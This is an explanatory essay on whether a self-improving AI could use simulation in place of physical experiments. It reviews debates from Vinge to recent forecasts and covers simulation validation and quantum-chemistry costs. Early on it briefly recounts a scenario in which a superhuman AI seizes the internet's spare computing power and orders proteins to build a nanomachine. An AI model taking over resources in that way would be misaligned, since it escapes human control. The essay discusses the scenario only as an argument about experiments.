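# Simulation accuracy and AI self-testing: could a self-improving system do without real experiments?

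## The objection, the reply and the premises between them

Some forecasts of very fast technological progress assume that an advanced AI could test its inventions by computation instead of waiting for people to build and measure them. Critics answer that computed tests are too inaccurate to replace real ones. Defenders reply that a system that keeps improving itself would eventually compute accurately enough. The dispute is more than thirty years old, and a single engine part can illustrate it.

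Suppose an AI system designs a jet engine turbine blade that should save fuel, and needs to know whether the blade will last in the engine's very hot gas. It can have a workshop cast the blade, run it in a test engine for several hundred hours and cut it open to look for cracks. Or it can solve the equations for gas flow, heat and stress. Say the alloy keeps its strength up to 1,000 degrees, and the computation gives 960 degrees for the hottest spot. If the computation is never wrong by more than 40 degrees, the engine test could not change the decision, so the system may as well skip it. If the error could be 80 degrees, the system can't tell from the computation whether the blade would stay below 1,000 degrees. The tolerance is the largest prediction error that would leave the decision about the design unchanged, which here is 40 degrees.

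An experiment is an intervention on the real system, or on a physical sample of it, whose outcome someone measures, such as running the blade in the test engine. A simulation is a computation that steps a model of a system forward, or solves the model's equations, to predict what the real system would do, such as computing the blade's temperature. In recursive self-improvement, an AI system improves AI systems, which then do the next round of improving. OpenAI warned of such a loop in 2023, as Transformer reported in *When AI starts writing itself*. Recursive self-improvement matters here because a system whose prediction of the blade's temperature is off by 80 degrees this year might build a successor whose prediction is off by 20.

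What is at stake in the choice is time. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that advanced AI threatens human survival, give a homely comparison in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book. A shopping trip takes three hours, two of them on horseback. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the riding to twelve minutes, but the hour in the shop remains, so the whole trip goes only 2.5 times faster. The same arithmetic applies to research. Let *f* be the share of a project's time that experiments take today, *s* the factor by which thinking speeds up, and *k* the factor by which the time spent on experiments shrinks. Then

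speed-up of the whole project = 1 / (*f*/*k* + (1 − *f*)/*s*).

The shopping trip has *f* = 1/3, *s* = 10 and *k* = 1. If *k* stayed at 1, even infinitely fast thinking would make the project only three times faster. Much of the argument since 1993 has been about how large *k* could become, and simulation is one way to raise it.

### How the dispute developed

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge made simulation central to the case for fast progress. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, quoted the statistician I. J. Good, who had argued in the 1960s that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design still better machines and so set off an "intelligence explosion". Vinge added an argument about the speed of trials. Natural selection tests each variation in the world itself, but people can run a "what if" in their heads, which Vinge said makes them thousands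 of times faster at solving many problems. He argued that machines running such trials faster still would leave humans as far behind as humans have left the other animals.

The analogy skips a step. An engineer's "what if" takes little effort because it is rough, and an engineer who has thought through a blade design still runs the blade in a test engine. Vinge did not ask how good the mental trials would have to be to replace the test engine.

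Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, attacked that gap in *Thinkism*, a 2008 post on his blog, The Technium. He was criticizing a scenario then in circulation, in which a smarter-than-human AI takes over the internet's spare computing power within hours, learns to design artificial proteins in a few more hours, and emails rush orders to laboratories. Two days later a courier delivers proteins that assemble themselves into a nanomachine. The scenario includes no experiments, and the first physical sample is already a working product.

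Kelly called the belief that intelligence alone can solve such problems "thinkism", and he had two objections to it. The first was that the necessary data do not exist yet. Nobody can work out how cells age by reading what biologists have already published, he argued, and physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. His second objection was about simulation. He granted that people will one day simulate a cell and run the simulation much faster than life, but somebody must still check the model against real cells (engineers call this validation), and that check can go no faster than the real cells do.

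Kelly's examples come from fields where basic facts are missing, but textbooks already hold the equations for heat and stress in a turbine blade. He also left out that a model needs checking only for each kind of use, while an experiment must be run for each design. One slow check can therefore support many fast designs, provided they stay close to what the check covered. His objection is strongest where every new design falls outside what earlier checks covered.

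Two replies followed, both mainly about faster experiments. The futurist Anders Sandberg had posted a list of things that might limit how fast an intelligence could amplify itself, including the gathering of empirical information. Loosemore and Goertzel (2011), in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, went through the list and argued that none of the limits was likely to hold. They wrote that some experiments that seem limited by the speed of nature are slow because nobody has thought of a quicker one. An AI studying chip-making, for example, might not have to wait for a silicon crystal to grow if it could devise a tiny experiment that yielded the same information sooner.

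Loosemore and Goertzel's main argument was that experiments are unlikely to be running as fast as physics allows already. Laboratories today are short of good scientists, so science would have had to reach two unrelated limits at the same moment, which they found implausible. With twice as many scientists, some would surely find faster methods. This argument is persuasive, but it shows only that *k* can rise above 1 and leaves open whether it can reach 2 or 2,000. They acknowledged this gap by making their headline possibility, a thousand years of science and technology in one year, conditional on the speed of physical experiments not becoming a significant factor.

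In *Think Twice*, Michael Anissimov (2013) answered Kelly point by point. He listed four ways to get more out of experiments: run them faster, run them more efficiently, run many in parallel, and choose better ones. His best example was an existing robotic system that performs 1,536 chemical experiments at once and uses 23 billionths of a litre of each compound. On simulation he went further than Loosemore and Goertzel. Once experiments had confirmed part of a model, he argued, an AI could run that part at millions of times the speed of the real process and treat the matter as routine, much as engineers now design a large bridge by calculating from known laws. But he also wrote that verifying the models would take real experiments. He and Kelly therefore agreed that models need physical checks, but disagreed about how many are needed and how slow they would be.

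The argument returned in 2022, after Yudkowsky had published a scenario much like the one that provoked Kelly, with proteins ordered online and mixed in a beaker. Nikita Sokolsky objected in *Contra EY: Can AGI destroy us without trial & error?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that new kinds of technology have always needed long trial and error. Lockheed designed and built the P-80 jet fighter in 143 days, but it had decades of aircraft to build on. The Wright brothers needed four years to build a working prototype, and mass manufacture took another 23. For vaccines made from messenger RNA, Sokolsky counted 36 years from the first synthesis to mass production. These periods include waits for money, ideas and customers as well as time spent on experiments, so they don't set a firm minimum for how long an AI would need. They do show a difference between improving an existing technology, such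 as giving an engine a better blade, and creating the first engine.

One commenter on the post thought the underlying disagreement was about how well an artificial general intelligence, or AGI (an AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities), could simulate physical systems. If it could simulate them perfectly, it would need no physical research and development, but below some high threshold of accuracy it would need people to run experiments at human speed. The commenter leaned towards optimism because physicists know the relevant laws, and an AGI might have the good software and computing power still needed in twenty years. The counter-argument, which Sokolsky added to the post, was that this assumes that physical systems are computable and that a computer can handle them efficiently.

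Designers need predictions that are accurate enough for a particular decision, not perfect ones. For the blade, that means accurate to within 40 degrees. Whether a prediction meets such a tolerance depends on more than software and computing power.

### Six premises

A simulation can replace a test only if all six premises below are true. The first five describe a simulator that is good enough at the time of the decision. The last is a prediction of how the system would make up for whatever the simulator lacks.

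1. **Physicists already know the laws that matter.** For the blade they are the laws of flowing gas, heat and stressed metal. Kelly's collider is the opposite case, because physicists build it in order to find out what the laws are.

2. **A computer can solve those laws accurately enough at an affordable cost.** Having an equation is different from having its solution. Nobody can follow every atom in a turbine blade, so engineers replace the atoms with averaged quantities such as temperature and stiffness, and the averaging brings errors of its own. Both of the assumptions in Sokolsky's post, computability and efficiency, belong here.

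3. **The system can know the starting state well enough.** Two castings from the same mould differ in their tiny pores and in the grain of the metal. A flawless calculation for the blade in the drawing may be wrong about the blade in the engine.

4. **The model leaves out no effect that matters.** If sand from a desert runway melts onto the blade and starts a crack, a model without sand will not predict the crack, however exactly it treats gas and metal. The journalist Timothy B. Lee makes the point about rockets in Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence*. Fuel sloshing in a tank can push a rocket off course, and a simulator can show this, but only if its builders already knew that sloshing was worth including.

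5. **The accuracy holds for the designs that the system picks.** Engineers may have checked the simulator on ordinary blades, and found it good to 20 degrees. An AI that searches a million shapes will end up with unusual ones, and it will tend to favour those whose temperature the simulator puts too low.

6. **Self-improvement supplies whatever is lacking faster than experiments would.** This one is a race. If the test engine gives its answer in four months and the self-improving system needs four years to build a good enough simulator, the defenders may be right about where simulation ends up and still lose the argument about the blade.

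Self-improvement most plainly addresses a shortfall in computing, since a better AI may find ways to solve the same equations with less computation. Facts about pores and sand are harder to obtain, because a system can work them out by thought alone only if existing records state them or allow them to be inferred. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) defends the optimistic side of the last premise. The research group expects AI systems to discover, inside a data centre, methods of learning that need very few examples, and expects those methods to carry over to physical work, much as one learning algorithm mastered both chess and Go. The resulting AI would still need data from real workplaces, which Forethought thinks it could gather within months if people cooperated.

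### The strong claim and the weak claim

How widely the premises must hold depends on the conclusion one wants to draw. The strong claim is that a sufficiently advanced AI would need no experiments at all, so the blade could go straight from the computer into an airliner. This requires every premise to hold for every design that matters, including the first of its kind, and one missed effect can bring down an aircraft. The weak claim is that the AI would need far fewer experiments. For example, it would try ten thousand shapes in simulation and ask the workshop to cast the best three. A poor prediction then usually means making another prototype, and even a simulator that only rules out the hopeless shapes saves months.

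The strong claim tends to enter the debate through scenarios like the courier's delivery, in which the first thing built works. Writers on the optimistic side nearly always state the weak claim as their general position. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that hard thinking can often replace a test, because old observations may already contain the answer, and they point to robots whose controllers learned in some cases purely in simulation. They also accept that very fast minds must sometimes wait for results. Lee was answering a reader, Isaac King, who had compared the physical world to a very large game of chess. A commenter at Understanding AI, apparently King, agreed in reply that even a superintelligence would certainly need external data for its simulations. The two still disagreed about how much better than human engineers it would be at building those simulations.

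In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse quantify the weak claim. They think it more likely than not that AI will bring a century of technological progress within a decade. They write that high-quality simulations could often replace physical experiments in fields such as materials science, biochemistry and robotics. Drug trials and particle physics would lag, but the forecast is an average over all fields, including some, such as mathematics, that need no laboratory. To allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, they raise their estimate of the required growth in AI research effort from a thousandfold to ten-thousandfold.

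That allowance is less cautious than it looks. In the formula above, extra thinking raises *s*, and once *s* is large, a further tenfold increase does almost nothing unless the thinking also raises *k*. MacAskill and Moorhouse give reasons why it would, chiefly that an AI workforce could spend the equivalent of millions of years of human labour on choosing and analysing the most useful experiments. The forecast depends much more on those reasons than on the amount of thinking.

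The weak claim also covers very different cases, depending on the size of *k*. Suppose experiments take up a third of a project's time, as the shop did in the shopping trip. To make the project ten times faster, an AI must cut the time spent on experiments to a bit less than a third of the original. To make it a thousand times faster, the pace that Loosemore and Goertzel had in mind, the AI must cut that time at least 333-fold, however fast it thinks. Ordinary engineering simulation might achieve the smaller cut, but the larger one comes close to the strong claim.

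The share of time that experiments take and the amount that simulation can save both vary by technology, and few people have tried to estimate either. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) argues that forecasters have thought hard about how capable AI might become, but much less about how difficult a given technology is to develop. It proposes that they pick one technology, state what they assume about the AI, and estimate how long the work would take. For the turbine blade, such an estimate would have to start with the size of the error in the figure of 960 degrees.

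## How accurate a simulation must be, and how anyone would know

An error of 40 degrees is neither large nor small until somebody has a decision to make. The turbine blade's tolerance came to 40 degrees only because the computation put its hottest spot that far below the alloy's limit of 1,000. A design with a computed temperature of 900 degrees would have a tolerance of 100 degrees, and a design at 990 would have a tolerance of 10. A simulator that is never wrong by more than 50 degrees could therefore replace the engine test for the cooler design but not for the hotter one. With *L* for the limit and *P* for the prediction,

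tolerance = |*L* − *P*|.

Designers can allow for simulation error by leaving a wider safety margin. More cooling air, for example, might lower the computed temperature from 990 to 900 degrees, but the new blade would then save less fuel than it should have. Designers with an inaccurate simulator can therefore still build an engine, but a worse one. Accuracy matters most for ambitious designs, which run close to the limits of the material.

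A simulation error of 20% can be harmless when a laboratory test will follow. Suppose a company wants the strongest of 1,000 possible glues, but its laboratory has time to test only 50. A simulation ranks all 1,000, and each predicted strength may be up to 20% too high or too low. If the best glue has a true strength of 100, its predicted strength is at least 80. It can miss the top 50 only if at least 50 other glues have predictions of 80 or more, which requires true strengths of at least 67. So the best glue reaches the laboratory unless 50 others are at least two-thirds as strong. If the simulation overstates every glue's strength by the same 20%, the ranking does not change.

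A 1% error in a simulation can destroy a spacecraft. A satellite in a circular orbit 200 kilometres up travels at about 7.8 kilometres per second. Suppose a simulation overstates a new rocket's final speed by 1%, and the rocket carries no spare fuel. The satellite arrives at the right height, but 78 metres per second too slow. Its path would dip below the Earth's surface on the far side of the planet, so it falls back to Earth before completing one orbit. Rocket builders include spare fuel partly to tolerate such errors.

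### Many predictions in a row

Most inventions depend on more than one prediction. Suppose a device works only if 100 separate steps all go as the simulation predicts, each prediction is right 99% of the time, and the errors are independent. The chance that the device works is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

For that chance to reach 90%, each prediction would have to be right about 99.9% of the time. With 1,000 steps at 99% accuracy each, the chance falls to about 1 in 23,000.

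This calculation weakens the strong claim (no experiments) much more than the weak one (far fewer experiments). If the courier's proteins must work at the first attempt, a 63% chance of failure is a serious obstacle. But on average only one of the 100 predictions is wrong, so a workshop that can build the device, find the faulty step and correct it may need only two or three prototypes.

The errors may not be independent, either. If all 100 predictions use the same figure for the strength of a chemical bond, they will tend to be right or wrong together. The chance that everything works could then be close to 99%, but a failure would spoil many steps at once and take longer to repair.

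### How engineers check a simulation

A tolerance is useful only with an estimate of the simulator's error. Engineers estimate that error in several steps, starting with verification, which means checking that a program solves its model's equations correctly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* divides verification into checking that the code carries out the intended procedure and then checking that the procedure comes close enough to the true solution. For example, a program that calculates the blade's temperature divides the metal into small cells. Suppose cells one millimetre wide give 950 degrees, half-millimetre cells give 958 and quarter-millimetre cells give 960. The answer rose by 8 degrees and then by 2. If each further halving adds a quarter as much as the one before, all further halvings together will add less than one degree.

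Validation means checking, against measurements, that the model describes the real system well enough for a stated use. Suppose engineers have an older blade with a thermometer at its hottest spot. The simulator gives 930 degrees for that spot and the thermometer shows 945, so the computed figure looks 15 degrees too low. But the thermometer may be off by 10 degrees, and uncertainty about the gas entering the test engine could shift the computed figure by 20. If those two errors are independent, they combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

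√(10² + 20²) ≈ 22 degrees.

The model's own error is therefore somewhere between 37 degrees too low and 7 degrees too high. Even a 37-degree error is within the new blade's tolerance of 40 degrees, but it leaves almost no room for uncertainty about the gas in the new engine. Engineers could narrow the range with a better thermometer, but not with a faster computer.

Calibration means adjusting poorly known numbers in a model until its output matches measurements. The engineers might adjust the rate at which heat passes from gas to metal until the simulator gives 945 degrees for the older blade. Because they forced that match, it is not evidence that the simulator is accurate, and they need a different measurement to validate it.

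Uncertainty quantification means estimating how far all the remaining doubts together could move the answer. A common method is to run the simulation thousands of times, each time drawing the gas temperature, the metal's properties and the other inputs from their plausible ranges. The engineers then count how often the hottest spot passes 1,000 degrees.

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) has built these steps into a series of standards, with separate volumes for solid structures, for fluid flow and heat transfer, and for medical devices. The standards tie validation to a stated use. Under the medical device standard, engineers first write down the question the model will help answer. The more heavily the decision will rest on the model, and the more harm a wrong decision could do, the more evidence they must collect. By that reasoning, a model that only helps a workshop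 choose which blade to cast next needs far less checking than one that is the sole reason for putting a blade into an airliner.

Babuška and Oden (2006), in *The Reliability of Computer Predictions*, judged that engineers can carry out verification with high confidence and that validation is the major bottleneck. A self-improving system could speed up verification without touching the physical world, because verification consists of mathematics and computing, but validation requires measurements, either new or previously recorded.

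In practice the two overlap. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Eric Winsberg argues that modellers choose their equations partly because a computer can handle them, and sometimes choose equations whose errors cancel those of the solving method. Agreement with measurements then supports the equations and the method together, but not either one alone. An AI that switched to a more exact solving method could make the predictions worse, so it would have to compare them with measurements again.

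### Whether validation is possible at all

Researchers disagree about what a successful check proves. Rykiel (1996) noted that some writers on ecological models considered validation essential and others considered it impossible. The best-known argument that it is impossible is *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994). Its examples include models that officials might use to decide whether nuclear waste would be safe under Yucca Mountain in Nevada.

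They took "verify" in its dictionary sense, to establish that something is true. Mathematicians can do this because they work in a closed system, where nothing outside the stated assumptions can affect the result. Rock and water form an open system. Geologists know how porous the rock is only where someone has sampled it, and measuring it everywhere would mean digging up the site. The model also averages over blocks that may be kilometres wide, so it leaves out the flow through individual pores.

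Agreement with data does not prove that a model is true, they argued, because different models can give the same output and two errors in one model can cancel. Similarly, someone who promises to stay at home if it rains may also stay at home in sunshine, so finding them at home does not prove that it is raining. Measurements can only confirm a model by degrees, more strongly when they are numerous and varied.

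The logic is sound, but it applies to far more than simulation. Oreskes and colleagues accept that nobody can verify any scientific hypothesis. That includes the hypothesis that the next blade will behave like the one in the test engine, so the argument gives no reason to prefer the engine test to a simulation. Engineers also don't claim that a model is true, only that its error stays within the tolerance for a stated use. Oreskes and colleagues anticipated this answer and asked who decides what is adequate. A regulator decides for nuclear waste, and the regulation may be poor, but the limit for the blade comes from the strength of the alloy, which a laboratory can measure.

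Their evidence is harder to rebut than their logic. They cited a review of five studies that compared earlier models' predictions with what later happened. None of the five models had predicted accurately. Often a model had matched past data well but still failed, because the modellers had misunderstood the site or had not foreseen how conditions would change. In several cases they had calibrated the model on a record too short to show the full range of natural conditions. Five studies is a small sample, and engineers know more about a metal blade than geologists know about the rock under a mountain. Still, the failures came when people used a calibrated model outside the conditions in which they had checked it, and a designer of new machines will often want to do the same.

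### Whether experiments deserve more trust

A separate dispute is whether an experiment gives better grounds for belief than a simulation of the same thing. Morgan (2005), in *Experiments versus models*, used examples from economics to argue that it does. Whoever builds a model chooses what goes into it, and can in principle trace even a surprising output back to those choices. An experiment can surprise too, but it can also "confound", Morgan's word for producing a result that existing theory cannot explain.

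Morgan's main case is a classroom market that the economist Edward Chamberlin described in 1948. He gave participants cards that limited the prices at which they could buy or sell, and let them bargain. The average price was lower than standard theory predicted, and the number of sales was higher. Chamberlin began to doubt that markets even tend towards equilibrium. Morgan attributed these results to the fact that the experiment contained real people making real choices, as the economy outside does, while a mathematical model contains only what the economist wrote down.

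The best reply comes from Parke (2014), in *Experiments, simulations, and epistemic privilege*. Simulations surprise researchers too, because nobody can foresee every consequence of a model and many run code that others wrote. Parke concluded that the advantage of either method depends on the context. Her reply shows that a simulation can teach people something new about the consequences of what they put in, but not that it can reveal an effect everyone left out. A test engine might reveal such an effect, such as the cracks that start from desert sand.

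An experiment has this advantage only if its design allows unexpected results. Morgan warned that economists can "over-tame" participants with so many rules that nothing unexpected can happen. Similarly, running a test engine only on filtered air can't reveal the problems that unfiltered air would cause.

Another philosopher, Wendy Parker, argued in 2009 that what matters is similarity to the target in the respects relevant to the question, not sharing a material with it. Her example, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, is a simulation of the solar system built on the best models of celestial mechanics. It represents the planets' orbits better than any experiment would, although it contains no planets. In a converse case from Winsberg's work, engineers simulate silicon devices on computers whose processors are also silicon, but the shared material does not turn the simulation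 into an experiment.

Roush (2017), in *The epistemic superiority of experiment to simulation*, agreed with Parker about material but still defended experiment. She objected that similar examples about weather and black holes compare a good simulation with the poor experiments that people can do. A fair comparison gives both investigators the same question, equal skill and the same background knowledge.

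Her test case is a 1909 experiment in which Hans Geiger and Ernest Marsden fired alpha particles (helium atoms without their electrons) at very thin gold foil and found that some bounced back. Whether any bounce back depends on how positive charge is distributed inside the atom, which physicists did not yet know. Anyone simulating the experiment in 1909 would have had to assume a distribution, and that assumption would have determined the result. Geiger and Marsden did not have to assume one because they used real gold atoms.

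Roush concluded that experiment is superior to simulation when two conditions hold. The first is that the answer depends on something the investigators do not know and do not need to know to read the result. The second is that the sample is of the same kind as the target, so they share the unknown feature. Gold atoms meet the second condition by nature, and tyres of one model meet it because a factory makes them alike. Buyers can therefore learn about the rest of the tyres from a road test of a few, even if the rubber recipe is secret. Where both conditions hold, a simulation is "one step behind", because its builder needs knowledge that the experimenter can do without.

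That conclusion leaves considerable room for simulation. Roush accepts that a simulation is just as good when nothing unknown affects the answer. Her comparison also sets aside cost and time, the main reasons to avoid experiments. Her second condition can fail in a workshop, because two castings from one mould differ, so a test of one blade is imperfect evidence about the next.

A designer also seldom needs the exact answer. If nobody knows the size of the pores in a cast blade, an AI can run the simulation for every plausible size. If the blade survives every run, the decision does not depend on the actual size. But this method covers only the unknowns that somebody has thought to list, and an engine test can expose others.

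### Trusting a model for a new device

People most want simulations where measurements are scarce, so they can rarely justify a simulation by comparing it with the thing it predicts. If that comparison were the only possible justification, simulation could not replace testing, because knowing that the simulator is right about the new blade would require running the blade. Roush distinguishes knowing enough to simulate something correctly from knowing that one knows enough. An AI might build a simulator that is accurate to 5 degrees, but if it cannot tell that simulator from one that is wrong by 80 degrees, it has no grounds for skipping the engine test.

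Biochemists face this problem with proteins, long chain molecules that fold into particular shapes. When Roush wrote, simulations could show intermediate stages of folding that instruments could not follow. Researchers had some confidence in those stages because the same simulations matched measurements of other things, such as the rate of folding and the final shape. They also expected any changed simulation to be compared with measurements again. A self-improving system would change its simulators constantly, but it could check each version against stored measurements at computer speed, as long as it had not already used those measurements for calibration.

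Such checks are a better guide to cases between the tested ones (interpolation) than to cases beyond them (extrapolation). Suppose engineers have tested blades in gas at 1,400 and 1,600 degrees and found simulator errors of 10 and 20 degrees, and have good reason to think the error changes by at most 1 degree for every 10 degrees of gas temperature. Then the error cannot exceed 25 degrees anywhere between the two tests, which is well within a tolerance of 40. At 1,800 degrees the same rule allows an error of up to 40, and it may no longer hold, for example because a protective coating melts at 1,700.

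Interpolation can also give wrong answers. A blade can run smoothly at two speeds but shake itself to pieces at a speed between them that matches its natural rate of vibration. Surrounding a complicated design with tested cases also takes many tests. Trying every combination of high and low values takes four tests for two adjustable features, 1,024 for ten and more than a million for twenty.

Good theory greatly reduces the number of tests needed. A turbine blade with an untried shape may still be made of a familiar alloy and operate at temperatures and stresses at which laboratories have tested that alloy many times. A simulation of the blade then extrapolates to a new shape while interpolating the behavior of each small piece of metal. Engineers rely on this when they check the parts of a simulation against separate experiments and then use the whole simulation for a new machine. Those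 experiments don't test how the parts affect one another, such as what happens where cooling air leaves the blade and meets the hot gas.

No known checklist closes that gap. *Trustworthy simulations and their epistemic hierarchy* (2021) draws on how physicists use simulation at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, to derive seven requirements a simulation must meet to substitute for experiments. The requirements also apply to systems that nobody can experiment on directly. But they are necessary, not sufficient, so a simulation could meet all seven and still be wrong about a new device.

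People can therefore trust a model of a new device without testing the whole device, provided that the materials, the conditions and the ways the parts interact all lie within what has already been checked. If any of these lies outside it, a smaller test may be enough. Suppose two simulators fit all the existing data but give 960 and 1,040 degrees for the new blade, because they treat its coating differently. An AI could look for a cheap experiment for which they predict different results, perhaps with a coin-sized piece of coated metal in a jet of hot gas, and leave the engine test for later. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes how a robot scientist called Adam studied yeast genes in this way. Adam computed which experiments would distinguish between competing hypotheses, but it still had to run them with laboratory robots and wait for the yeast to grow before it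 could revise the probability of each hypothesis.

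## Solving the equations of chemistry and materials

Whether the coating on a turbine blade holds or melts depends on how its electrons bind its atoms together. An AI that could compute that binding accurately might not need to test a sample in a jet of hot gas. This would require the first two premises to hold at the scale of atoms, namely that the physical laws are known and that their equations can be solved with the computing power available.

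### The laws behind everyday matter

In *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes*, Carroll (2021) argues in detail that physicists already have these laws. He argues that the Core Theory completely describes the particles and forces behind biology, chemistry and technology. This theory combines the Standard Model of particle physics with Einstein's theory of gravity for all but very strong gravitational fields.

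The argument depends on modern quantum field theories having a known range of energies in which they should hold, because whatever happens at much higher energies has almost no effect there. Older theories had no such range. Nobody could tell from Newton's law of gravity where it would fail, and it turned out to fail where gravity is strong, which is why it gets Mercury's orbit slightly wrong. Colliders have tested the Core Theory up to about 100 billion electronvolts per particle. Pulling two bonded carbon atoms apart takes 3.6 electronvolts, and even the nuclear reactions in the Sun involve no more than about 100 million.

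If an undiscovered particle interacted noticeably with ordinary atoms, it would also appear when physicists smash ordinary particles together, and they have not seen one. Particles too heavy for today's colliders to produce would be too rare to affect everyday objects. An undiscovered force would have to be weaker than gravity at distances above a tenth of a millimetre, and less than a millionth as strong as electromagnetism at the scale of an atom.

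Carroll offers good reasons rather than proof, and he assumes that quantum mechanics and relativity keep working where physicists have tested them. He also says it would be ludicrous to claim the same understanding of higher levels, such as psychology. For engines, drugs and materials, though, the first premise looks safe. Carroll writes that the pion, discovered in 1947, was arguably the last new particle or force to find a use in technology. Kelly's collider is therefore a poor model for most industrial research. Physicists know the laws that govern coatings, but laboratories still test coatings because nobody can solve the equations for a real one.

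### Why the equation is hard to solve

At the energies of chemistry, the laws reduce to the Schrödinger equation, with corrections for relativity when the atoms are heavy:

HΨ = EΨ.

Ψ is the wave function, which assigns a number to every possible arrangement of the electrons. The square of that number's size gives the probability of the arrangement. H is a mathematical operation that stands for the total energy. The equation holds for wave functions that H only multiplies by a number, the energy E. The lowest possible E is the ground-state energy. Chemists compare such energies to predict which bonds will form and how quickly.

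If the atomic nuclei stay still, and the units are chosen to remove the physical constants,

H = −½ Σᵢ ∇ᵢ² + Σᵢ V(rᵢ) + Σ₍ᵢ<ⱼ₎ 1/|rᵢ − rⱼ|.

Here rᵢ is the position of electron i, the term with ∇² is the electrons' kinetic energy, and V is the pull of the nuclei. The last sum, the electron interaction term, runs over every pair of electrons, which repel each other more strongly the closer they are.

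Without that last term, a computer could treat each electron separately. Take one sodium atom and one chlorine atom, the basic unit of table salt, which have 28 electrons between them. A grid with 10 points in each of three dimensions has 1,000 points, so 28 separate electrons would need 28,000 numbers. Because of the repulsion, the likely position of one electron depends on the positions of all the others. The computer then needs a number for every combination of positions, which comes to

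1,000²⁸ = 10⁸⁴.

The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Because electrons are interchangeable, many of the combinations are duplicates, but removing them still leaves about 10⁶². The count also rises very fast with the number of electrons. The smallest repeating block of rutile, a common form of titanium dioxide, has 76 electrons, and the same grid would need 10²²⁸ numbers.

A full table is therefore impossible for any computer, however it is programmed. It is also unnecessary, because the wave functions of real substances have patterns. For example, electrons avoid their near neighbours and are hardly affected by the detailed behaviour of distant ones. Every practical method reduces the computation by assuming some such pattern, and makes errors where the pattern doesn't hold.

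### Approximations and what they cost

Density functional theory (DFT) replaces the wave function with the electron density ρ, the average number of electrons around each point. On the grid above, that is 1,000 numbers instead of 10⁸⁴. In the 1960s Pierre Hohenberg, Walter Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham showed that the density is enough to find the ground-state energy:

E₀ = the minimum over all ρ of ( ∫ V(r) ρ(r) dr + F[ρ] ).

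V changes from one substance to the next, but F, which covers the electrons' motion and their repulsion, is the same for every molecule and material. DFT is exact in principle because F exists, but nobody has a usable formula for all of it, so in practice DFT is approximate. Luise, Huang and colleagues (2025) write in *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning* that users must choose among hundreds of approximations to the unknown part, often guided by experimental results. The computation grows as N³ for the less demanding approximations, where N is the number of electrons, and as N⁴, N⁵ or faster for more accurate ones.

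The GW method is better suited to predicting the energy needed to add an electron to a material or remove one. It accounts for how the other electrons rearrange in response. In its standard form, the amount of computation grows as about N⁴ with system size N.

Coupled cluster theory starts from a picture in which each electron responds only to the average effect of the others, then adds corrections for electrons that move in pairs, in threes and so on. Chemists often call the version with pairs and an estimate for threes their gold standard, at least for molecules that the starting picture describes fairly well. The computation this version needs grows as about N⁷, where N is the size of the molecule, so doubling the size multiplies the computation by about 128.

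The powers matter more than they may appear to. Suppose a machine with 128 processor cores takes one minute to run a simple DFT calculation on 100 valence electrons (the outer electrons, which form bonds). Suppose also that GW differs only in the power of N. The running times would then be:

| Method | 100 electrons | 1,000 electrons | 10,000 electrons |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFT (N³) | 1 minute | 17 hours | 2 years |
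| GW (N⁴) | 100 minutes | 2 years | 19,000 years |

Better software and larger computers can shorten these times. In 2020 Mauro Del Ben and colleagues used both to run GW calculations on more than 10,000 electrons within minutes, on the whole of Summit, then one of the world's fastest supercomputers. Approximations can also lower the powers. In *Is there evidence for exponential quantum advantage in quantum chemistry?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2022) tested a version of coupled cluster that neglects most of the interaction between distant electrons. On chain molecules of 20 to 120 carbon atoms, its running time grew almost in proportion to length. On shorter chains, for which measurements exist, the error per carbon atom stayed constant. An AI that is good at inventing algorithms could plausibly find more speedups like these.

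### How accurate the answers are

A material's band gap is a range of energies that its electrons cannot have. It determines the colour of an LED and which part of sunlight a solar cell absorbs. The simplest version of DFT, which treats the electrons near each point as part of a uniform gas, often underestimates the gap by a factor of two or more. In 2006 Mark van Schilfgaarde, Takao Kotani and Sergey Faleev compared calculated gaps with measured ones. A quick form of GW was off by 20% or more for some materials. Their full form was much more accurate, but was still off by about 7% for calcium oxide, 8% for diamond and 11% for zinc oxide.

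Methods have improved since. Max Großmann and colleagues reported in 2025 that the 2006 version of GW overestimates band gaps by about 15%. When they added a correction for the attraction between electrons and the holes they leave behind, the gaps were accurate enough to expose doubtful measurements. But good results on known materials do not guarantee an error below 1% for a crystal nobody has made.

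Whether an 8% error in the band gap matters depends on the device. An LED made of a material with a computed gap of 2.7 electronvolts should glow blue, at a wavelength of about 460 nanometres, but if the true gap is 2.5, it will glow blue-green, at about 500. But a solar cell with a single absorbing layer can reach nearly the same maximum efficiency with any gap between about 1.1 and 1.4 electronvolts, so an error of that size would often do no harm.

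Chemical reactions are less forgiving, because their rates depend exponentially on energy. Molecules must get over an energy barrier to react, and an error ΔE in the height of the barrier changes the predicted rate by a factor of

exp(ΔE / RT),

where T is the temperature and R a constant. At room temperature RT is about 0.59 kilocalories per mole, so an error of 1 kilocalorie per mole changes the rate about fivefold. This is why chemists call an error below about 1 kilocalorie per mole "chemical accuracy". At 1,000 degrees Celsius, near the turbine blade's limit, the same error changes the rate by only about half.

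Suppose a drug ingredient can form by a wanted reaction or an unwanted one, and a calculation finds that the energy barrier for the wanted one is 1 kilocalorie per mole lower. The factory should get about five times as much of the wanted product as the unwanted one. If the calculation could be off by 1 kilocalorie per mole in either direction, the true ratio could be anything from 1 to about 29. This uncertainty may not matter if the factory can separate the two products, but otherwise chemists would have to run the reaction to find the ratio.

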